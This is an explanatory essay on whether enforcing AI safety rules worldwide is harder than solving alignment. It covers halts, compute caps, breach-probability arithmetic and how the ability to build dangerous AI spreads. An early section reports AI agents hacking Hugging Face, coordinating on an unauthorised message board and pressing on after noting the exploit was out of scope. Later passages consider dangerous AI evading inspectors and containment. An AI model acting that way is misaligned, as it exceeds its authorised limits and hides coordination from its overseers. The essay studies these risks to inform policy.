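# Is enforcing AI safety worldwide harder than solving alignment?

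## What is being compared

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If one developer learns how to build a safe system, another can still build an unsafe one. If a single unsafe system could cause a global catastrophe, someone has to ensure that nobody in any country builds one for as long as the danger lasts. Some writers think this worldwide enforcement is harder than alignment.

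In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight illustrates the worry with a daydream. A smart and careful person builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. Somebody else sees how well it works and builds another without the same care, and everyone dies. So it seems that someone must also prevent unsafe AI "anywhere, forever". Dynomight lists the obvious remedies, such as regulating AI development, keeping research secret, restricting hardware or watching everybody, and says they have little to do with the technical problem and are "perhaps harder" than it. Dynomight leaves that as a question and doesn't estimate how hard either problem is.

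### Terms

Small failures of alignment already happen. In one case, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face over several days. They coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the case. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (quoted in Großmann, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026).

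Writers disagree about what an aligned system should follow. Großmann lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. A system aligned with the intentions of whoever directs it will also serve a person with terrible plans. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* asks how long it would take before someone told an obedient AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also sees the fundamental danger in the raw power that superintelligence would give people, and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than in rogue machines. (Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) A rule that only required every system to be aligned would therefore miss part of the danger.

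A safety protocol is a rule on how people may build or use advanced AI. It might require a test for dangerous capabilities before release, or ban a whole class of systems. Companies have written something similar for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such initiatives are voluntary, but the argument about enforcement concerns protocols that bind everyone whose compliance matters.

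A relevant actor is any state, company or group able to build AI dangerous enough to cause a global catastrophe. A government with a national AI programme or a company with several very large data centres might qualify. A student with a laptop does not, as long as building dangerous AI takes more than a laptop. A defector is a relevant actor that breaks the protocol, openly or in secret. Defectors need not be malicious; the second builder in Dynomight's daydream, for example, is only sloppy.

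Enforcement means detecting breaches and stopping or punishing them. Verification is the part of enforcement that establishes whether parties are complying. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs. Inspectors verify compliance by visiting a data centre and examining its records. If they find a secret run, other governments can carry out the rest of enforcement by cutting off the offender's supply of chips.

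Finally, proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run dangerous AI to more actors. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and modify its trained parameters, and any group with the necessary hardware can run it. If that model were dangerous, a protocol would immediately have to bind many more parties.

### Two tasks called global coordination

People use "global coordination" to mean two different tasks. One is getting every relevant actor to use a safe method once researchers have solved alignment. The other is holding every relevant actor back until somebody finds such a method.

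Where a safe method exists, much of the temptation to break the protocol comes from the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to maintain safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, which gives its rivals little reason to hold back. If the tax fell to zero, most developers would lose their motive to break the protocol, though careless and ill-intentioned ones would remain.

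Developers do not seem to adopt good safety methods just because the methods work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better ones will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. This is evidence about what developers do under mostly voluntary rules, and weaker evidence about what they would do if someone enforced the rules.

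Restraining AI developers worldwide is a different task from solving alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international halt, meaning an agreement to stop developing more capable AI, usually until stated conditions are met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the milder proposal that developers slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

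A developer or country that holds back alone may achieve nothing. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, describes how pushing AI forward too fast could lead to catastrophe, while going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause it. Between states, this bind takes the form of mutual suspicion. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that restraint is rational for Washington only if it is confident enough that Beijing is also constrained, and vice versa. Amodei proposes action inside companies, among companies and governments, and globally. Wagman calls the global level "by far the hardest", but that compares it with other forms of coordination, not with alignment.

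The claim that enforcement is harder applies to both tasks, but not equally. Once a safe method exists, the main argument for the claim is that the protocol has no obvious end date and each new relevant actor must also comply. The temptation to cheat is comparatively mild, because an actor that complies can still build powerful AI. The temptation is strongest during a halt, when each party gives up building powerful AI while fearing that a rival will build it, but a halt has a natural end.

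How long a halt must last depends on alignment research. If alignment proves very difficult, the halt has to last longer, which makes enforcement harder too, since a fifty-year halt is a very different policy from a two-year one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also warns that even if alignment turned out to be quick, other problems of uncertain difficulty would need attention during a halt. The other task begins when the halt ends, because somebody must then make every relevant actor use the method that the researchers found.

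Solving alignment might also achieve what enforcement is meant to achieve. Dynomight considers a guardian AI, a system safe enough to trust and strong enough to protect everyone from dangerous systems that come later. But many ways of making an AI safe also make it weak. A guardian with limited capabilities would lose to an unlimited rival, one that only answers questions could not act, and one confined to a box could not stop an attack outside it. Dynomight concludes that whoever built the guardian would have to order it to prevent all new AI by any means necessary, hope that its head start was too large for anyone to catch up, or hope that making it safe did not make it less effective. If either hope came true, the comparison between the two problems would largely stop mattering. The order to prevent all new AI would amount to enforcement by a machine, which people might object to.

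### What a frontier model takes

Dynomight opens with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* imagines a "black ball", a technology that civilisation in its present form could not survive. Dynomight's example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Stopping people from building it would take a world government and total surveillance. How well the comparison fits AI depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more resources than building that weapon would. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

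Much of that pays for compute, the computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

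A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for data-centre hardware of the mid-2020s, would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them working together would take about a month. That many chips need a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them, which is why so many proposals for control begin with the hardware.

The other ingredients are harder to see. Developers need training data, which they collect from across the internet and then filter. They also need algorithms, which include the design of the network and the procedures for training it. Most leading models share one published design, the transformer, but differ in methods that companies may or may not disclose. Developers need skilled people too, especially for post-training, when they refine the raw model with further examples and rewards. The whole process produces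 a set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another.

The difference between objects and information matters a good deal for controlling AI. Chips come from factories, and data centres stay in one place. Algorithms and weights are information, so a thief can copy them without removing anything, and a developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies. Skilled people can change employers or countries and take their knowledge with them.

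The hardware requirement can also change. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and decentralised training, which divides the work among separate sites. Both make many projects less dependent on one large computing centre. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, by itself it helps followers catch up but does not advance the frontier.

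As of December 2026, the strongest models do long stretches of technical work unaided. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The gains are clearest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. These models are well short of superintelligence, but AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI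 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

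### Three meanings of "harder"

Alignment is a research problem and enforcement is mostly a political one, so calling one harder than the other can mean several things.

"Harder" can mean that enforcement is less likely to succeed. Let A be the event that researchers solve alignment before anyone builds a catastrophic system, and E the event that enforcement then holds. The chance that both go well is P(A) × P(E given A), and enforcement is harder if P(E given A) is smaller than P(A). The two probabilities are harder to separate for a halt, because slow alignment research lowers the chance that the halt lasts long enough.

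The answer also depends on what counts as success. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) says global coordination requires shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement, and is unrealistic under current mistrust. It says partial coordination among willing actors still has value. Partial coordination might be enough for E if none of the actors left outside can build anything catastrophic, but if even one can, it may only delay a catastrophe.

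"Harder" can also mean requiring more resources and sacrifices. Alignment research requires salaries and compute, and its results may carry an alignment tax. Enforcement requires inspections and diplomatic effort, and in the extreme case Dynomight imagines, everyone loses their privacy. During a halt, people would also forgo AI's benefits; Amodei, who wants a slower pace, also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The task that requires more may still be the one more likely to succeed.

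Finally, "harder" could mean that enforcement has to last longer. On the usual view, researchers need to solve alignment only once, whereas a protocol has to bind every relevant actor indefinitely. Großmann argues that alignment changes with the environment in which AI systems operate, so nobody can solve it once and for all. If he is right, neither task ends, and duration distinguishes them less clearly.

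## The argument that enforcement is harder, premise by premise

The contrast between solving alignment once and enforcing a protocol indefinitely is the end of a longer argument, and a reader can accept some of its steps and reject others. In order, they are:

1. Unsafe AI is dangerous by default. Unless its builders take special care, a highly capable system will do serious harm.
2. One unsafe system can cause a global catastrophe.
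3. The number of relevant actors grows.
4. Enforcement must therefore succeed everywhere and always.
5. Alignment needs to succeed only once.

If every actor has some fixed chance of breaking the protocol each year, and the number of actors keeps growing, somebody will break it sooner or later. This is not enough to show that enforcement is harder. A breach might not end in catastrophe, because someone might notice it in time or other systems might limit the damage.

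A task that requires only one success can still be harder than one that requires many. If each routine operation has a 99.9% chance of success, a surgeon has about a 90% chance of performing a hundred of them without a failure. That is much more likely than succeeding at a single operation with a 10% chance of success.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Much of this argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) sorts ways of reducing the danger by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough will, talent and money to finish a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, and can succeed even if a few refuse. A unanimous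 strategy fails if even one small group defects, and he considers such strategies impossible.

The kind of strategy needed for AI depends on what AI systems can do to each other and to people. Yudkowsky, who calls a safe system "Friendly", works through four cases.

A majoritarian strategy is enough if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority. Yudkowsky compares this with civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm, but not on a global scale. Laws could then require researchers to report how they keep their systems safe, or penalise those whose systems cause damage. These laws would not prevent every mistake, but a majoritarian strategy does not require that.

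An easy local strategy is enough if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage and a single Friendly AI, with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. One good project would then protect everyone, even if it finished late.

The local strategy becomes very hard if there is a first-mover effect, where the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly and stop hostile AIs if it is Friendly. One group of researchers then has to succeed only once, but on the first try and before anyone less careful builds an AI.

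A strategy must be unanimous if a single AI can destroy humanity despite everything Friendly AIs do to protect it, and no AI is powerful enough to stop people from building more systems. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually turns up. Building AIs that deliberately stay below some level of ability does not help if they are too weak to stop the others, because people will keep building more.

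The argument that enforcement is harder assumes that the world is like the card deck. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely in 2008, when he expected a first-mover effect and wanted to concentrate on making the first AI Friendly, a view he later changed. If he was right about the first mover, people mainly have to enforce safety until that system exists, and the technical problem is harder than usual because nobody gets a second attempt.

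A reviewer of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that contains the chapter, found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. But the reviewer added that the argument only requires the first-mover advantage to be important, and that this depends only weakly on speed. A system that took two years to become unbeatable could have the same effect as one that took a week if nobody caught up in the meantime, though governments would have far more time to intervene.

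Yudkowsky also says in the chapter that it is "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to change politics worldwide. That is surely right, but it does not show that alignment is easier than enforcement, because a funded alignment project can still fail. His remarks on timing are closer to the modern claim. He writes that speeding up a desirable technology is a local task, while slowing down a dangerous one is difficult and needs most people to cooperate, and halting one usually needs everyone.

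### The time limit in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 4 he says people cannot just decide not to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), because the chips it runs on are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can.

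Even if all the powerful actors held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up. Restraint would therefore delay the deadline for solving alignment but not remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

Point 4 supports the idea that enforcement is very hard, but Yudkowsky uses it to explain why alignment is hard. He thinks researchers have to solve alignment before weaker actors catch up and on the first critical try, and that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. So the spread of the ability to build dangerous AI makes both enforcement and alignment harder.

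He gives no calculation for the five actors in two years. The length of a delay also matters. If only a few companies are near the frontier, persuading one to slow down or stop publishing might gain months or years for alignment research. Several such delays could add up to enough time, even if none could last forever.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make one from glass, metal and a battery. He wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

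Suppose the American government then bans nuclear physics and closes university departments. The expelled students wonder what the danger might be, and some of them eventually work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently. The authorities can try to confiscate glass and batteries instead, but some people will have hidden theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities have been destroyed, nobody uses electricity or glass, police often raid private homes, and people found with forbidden materials may face execution on the spot. Enforcement more or less works in that world, but few people would accept those conditions in advance.

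Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for a world with three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. Second, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved. Third, people have a wide range of motives, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

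He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom also shows that civilisation's survival depends on how much damage one success can do. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with a year of equally hard work, make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Whether AI is more like the bomb or the disease depends on whether one unsafe system can cause a global catastrophe.

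A world can be vulnerable even without proliferation, because a handful of actors is enough for disaster if each has a strong reason to take the risk. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would take ten more years. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would. As long as a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, AI looks more like this case than like bombs made from glass and batteries.

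### The arithmetic of actor-years

Bostrom relies on the law of large numbers. He says that having a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would do it. But if everyone could destroy a city, he thinks hundreds of people plausibly would.

The same reasoning applies to a safety protocol. An actor-year is one relevant actor being bound by the protocol for one year. Let *p* be the chance that an actor breaks out in a given year, and *N* the total number of actor-years. If *p* is the same for everyone and the breaches are independent, the chance of no breach at all is

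(1 − *p*)^*N*

Take *p* = 0.1%, which is only an illustration. Five actors over 20 years make 100 actor-years, and 0.999^100 is about 90%. Now let the number of actors start at five and double every two years, which means growth of about 41% a year:

| Years since the start | Actors in that year | Total actor-years | Chance of no breach so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 36 | 96% |
| 10 | 113 | 374 | 69% |
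| 14 | 453 | 1,533 | 22% |
| 20 | 3,620 | about 12,300 | about 4 in a million |

To get back to a 90% chance over 12,300 actor-years, *p* would have to fall to about 1 in 117,000 a year.

Half of those actor-years come in the last two years, so the result depends heavily on the doubling continuing to the end. By then, more than 3,600 actors could each build AI dangerous enough to cause a global catastrophe. There are about 200 countries, so nearly all of these actors would have to be companies and smaller groups. If the number of actors stopped doubling after ten years and stayed at 113, the chance of reaching year 20 without a breach would be about 22%. Those odds are still poor, but a protocol that achieved them might be worth having.

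The result is just as sensitive to *p*. With five actors over 20 years, the chance of no breach falls from 90% when *p* is 0.1% to 37% when it is 1%, and to about 0.6% when it is 5%. The five-actor case therefore looks safe only because it assumes a low *p*. During a halt, when the temptation to cheat is strongest, *p* could plausibly reach these higher values.

### Are the odds fixed and independent?

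The formula treats breaches as independent across actors and years. But actors are under the same treaty, watch each other and respond to the same events, so their breaches will tend to cluster.

Suppose nobody knows whether a treaty is well designed. It is equally likely to be good, in which case *p* is 0.01%, or bad, in which case *p* is 0.19%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of no breach over 12,300 actor-years rises from 4 in a million to about 15%, because a good treaty might prevent every breach. Over 100 actor-years, this uncertainty makes almost no difference to the chance of no breach.

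Shared causes can also make things worse. If there is also a 2% chance each year that the whole treaty collapses, perhaps because two members go to war, the chance that five actors get through 20 years falls from 90% to about 60%. With few actors, the treaty collapsing is a bigger danger than one actor deciding to cheat.

One breach can also lead to another. Bostrom expects that after a first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would think of doing the same. The formula measures only the chance of the first breach, which this effect doesn't change. But the effect matters a lot if catastrophe takes several breaches, or if others would leave the treaty merely because they suspect cheating.

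Dependence therefore makes the figure of 4 in a million hard to believe, but does not make enforcement easy.

Policy can also change *p*, or the number of actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI with fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents, which great powers have long denied to terrorists, and argues that states can similarly keep AI chips and weaponizable systems from rogue actors. Bostrom suggests that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA, which would also reduce the number of actors to watch. Inspections and penalties would lower *p* for the remaining actors, and so would alignment research that lowered the alignment tax.

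If the number of actors doubles every two years, though, *p* has to halve every two years to stop the yearly chance of a breach from rising. A reader commenting on Dynomight's post argues that restrictions would mostly hold back ethical developers, while unethical ones went underground. That would leave fewer actors, but less ethical ones on average. How serious this is depends on whether people working in secret can get the hardware. It is a bigger problem for rules that anyone with a stolen model can ignore than for limits on the largest data centres.

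### Does one breach mean catastrophe?

The formula gives the chance of a breach, but a breach matters this much only if it leads to a catastrophe. Critics question several steps in the argument that it would, starting with the premise that unsafe AI is dangerous by default.

A writer for Econlib (2016), an economics website, answered Yudkowsky's point that AI is not "automatically nice" by asking what creature, group or species is, and said that humanity certainly isn't. The writer proposed a weaker premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and found it plausible. The weaker premise is still a reason to worry about AI, but it lowers the effective value of *p*. If only one unsafe system in ten would turn out to be dangerous, that value is ten times smaller.

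Defenders of the premise give reasons to expect harm even if nobody builds a malicious machine. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the usual case with the claim that any superhuman system is likely to pursue goals. Such behaviour is valuable to businesses, and training may produce it even when nobody intends it. She then lists gaps in the case. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, examine the claim that advanced systems would probably seek power in dangerous ways as a means to their goals. That claim holds only under certain assumptions, so "dangerous by default" is better read as a claim about probability than as a certainty.

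Another doubt is whether one system could do so much damage. In a blog post about, and named after, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson considers a scenario in which an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within days. He suspects there must be practical bottlenecks that nobody has fully accounted for. This is a good objection to that scenario but a weaker one to the premise, because a catastrophe could be much slower and need no exotic technology. Bostrom's disease, for example, would only have to be released once.

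Yudkowsky says that whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural fact about AI, which people can't choose any more than they can choose the speed of light. This seems too strong, since the damage also depends on what the system attacks.

Dynomight gives the example of a country that could survive many nuclear bombs by emptying its cities, though not as the same civilisation. The most powerful warhead in the American stockpile does heavy damage within about 3 kilometres. At the average population density of the continental United States, a circle of that radius would contain about 1,200 people. Manhattan is around 670 times as dense. Dynomight doubts that this kind of defence would work against AI, because the AI is assumed to be much smarter than the people protecting themselves. If they divided the population into sealed cells of five million to stop an engineered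 virus, the AI could make one that birds carry.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* favours this kind of protection more strongly, recommending resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. The disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do. Better defences of hospitals, power grids and laboratories could prevent many disasters involving a system somewhat more capable than today's, but they might do very little against the adversary that Dynomight has in mind.

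Enforcers may also catch a breach before it does harm. If they stop nine out of ten in time, the chance of avoiding a harmful breach over 12,300 actor-years rises from 4 in a million to about 29%. If they stop 99 out of 100, it rises to about 88%, nearly as high as with five actors and no breaches stopped in time. Enforcers have weeks or months to notice a defector that starts a large training run from scratch, but much less time if it steals a finished model.

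Even a breach that nobody catches might not be fatal if other AI systems can contain it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have suggested using more powerful defensive AIs against misuse. According to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, the plan holds some promise but has two conditions. Developers need to know how to align the defensive systems reliably, which they currently do not, and the defenders have to keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI. They could lose that advantage if attack is easier than defence (infecting people, for example, might be much easier than curing them), or if safety makes them slower or less capable. The same problem arises in Yudkowsky's majoritarian case and with a single guardian AI.

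Together, these objections can substantially lower the estimated risk. Suppose that half of all breaches involve a system that is actually dangerous, that enforcers stop half of those in time, and that defensive AIs contain half of the rest. One breach in eight would then be catastrophic. With 12,300 actor-years and *p* still at 0.1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 21%, and with 100 actor-years it is about 99%.

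Multiplying the halves assumes they are independent, and they may not be. An AI clever enough to be dangerous is also more likely to hide from inspectors and to beat the systems meant to contain it, so the safeguards would tend to fail together when people need them most.

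## How the ability to build dangerous AI spreads

The actor-year table is based on the assumption that the number of relevant actors doubles every two years. Nobody has measured that rate, because nobody knows exactly what it takes to build dangerous AI. But researchers have measured how fast a given ability gets cheaper and how soon the public can download a model that matches the leading ones. Both trends should increase the number of actors, which is very small in 2026.

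### Few developers and fewer chip makers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. In November 2026 the two leaders were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Staying at the top is expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

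The hardware comes from even fewer places. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Only a few suppliers make the specialized memory and lithography machines those factories need. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that this concentration makes hard caps on AI computation enforceable, because governments can work through the companies that already control the supply.

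China is building a second supply chain for AI chips, but it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

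Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. He also warns that a small untracked share can still be a large quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued and inspectors always missed 1% of the total, after five years the missed chips would have more computing power than all the world's AI chips had at the start.

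### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. They improve the network and the training procedure, filter their data, and use other models to generate better data. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on the capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter as much, and scores 148 (Epoch AI publishes both figures).

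Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. That study covers only pre-training, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, tries to cover all of training. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Anson Ho, who wrote it, says his guess might change from day to day.

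*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. It finds a fall by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called this an overestimate, but also thought that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy methods they know will work. The higher figures are therefore more relevant once somebody has built a dangerous model, while the lower ones may better indicate how soon the first one becomes possible.

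All these estimates are based on limited data. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Ho also admits to writing a paper that assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. A critic has argued that, without this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Chips get cheaper too. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). This lets more actors afford a given training run, though it doesn't help them stay under a cap on FLOP. If *g* is 3, the two trends together cut the cost of a fixed ability 4.5-fold a year, so matching a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $270,000 in five years. A similar drop has already happened on a small scale. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*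 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Training does not necessarily get cheaper at the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that prices for using models also reflect better hardware, companies' pricing decisions and a tradeoff between training and running costs. A developer who uses ten to a hundred times as much compute for training can make a model that needs about a tenth as much compute to run, so a model that is very cheap to use may have been unusually expensive to build. After adjusting for hardware, the paper attributes a 3.22-fold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models to better algorithms, with a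 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The full 13-fold fall matters most once a dangerous model exists, because it then determines who can afford to use a copy.

### How long a cap on training would last

Suppose a dangerous model takes *F* FLOP to train today, and a treaty bans training runs above *C*. If *g* stays constant, the same model will take *F*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Once that number falls to *C*, anyone can train the model without breaking the treaty. The cap therefore fails after

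*t* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

years. Take *F* = 10^26 and *C* = 10^24, which are only illustrations, since nobody knows *F*. The cap then lasts 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 11.4 years if *g* is 1.5. With the published estimates, it fares as follows:

| Estimate | *g* | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end of the 80% interval | 2 | 6.6 |
| Epoch AI, pre-training only | 2.8 | 4.4 |
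| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, high end of the 80% interval | 50 | 1.2 |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 | 1.1 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, making the cap ten times stricter adds only one year if *g* is 10. If research slowed so that one year's gains took two years, the cap would last four years instead of two. This is why some proposals would also restrict research on algorithms.

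Governments could also keep lowering the cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes an initial limit of 10^24 FLOP that the parties would meet to review at least once a year, because they expect dangerous AI to need less and less compute. To keep the same margin of safety, they would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. If *g* is 3, the limit would fall to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years.

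That would change what enforcers have to look for. At the rate assumed earlier for a data-centre chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month on a thousand chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, while a run of 10^21 FLOP takes about a month on one chip. Aguirre, who favours caps on compute, concedes in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that such rules "won't work forever".

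The formula's value for *g* may be too high, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. In a comparison Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older network design to get the same result in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most progress is like this, developers under a cap would lose much of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, in an extreme version of this case, capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. But according to the paper, researchers who faced a lasting limit might put their effort into methods for small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Every estimate of *g* comes from years in which the leading developers could use as much compute as they could buy, so the rate under a cap is a guess.

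The formula may also be too optimistic, because it counts only training. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer. Barnett points out that this could make a model that complies with the cap dangerous, in which case inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

### Copying a finished model

Most actors don't need to train a dangerous model if they can get somebody else's. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

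The easiest way to get a dangerous model is to wait for an open-weight release. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute had put it at four to seven months.

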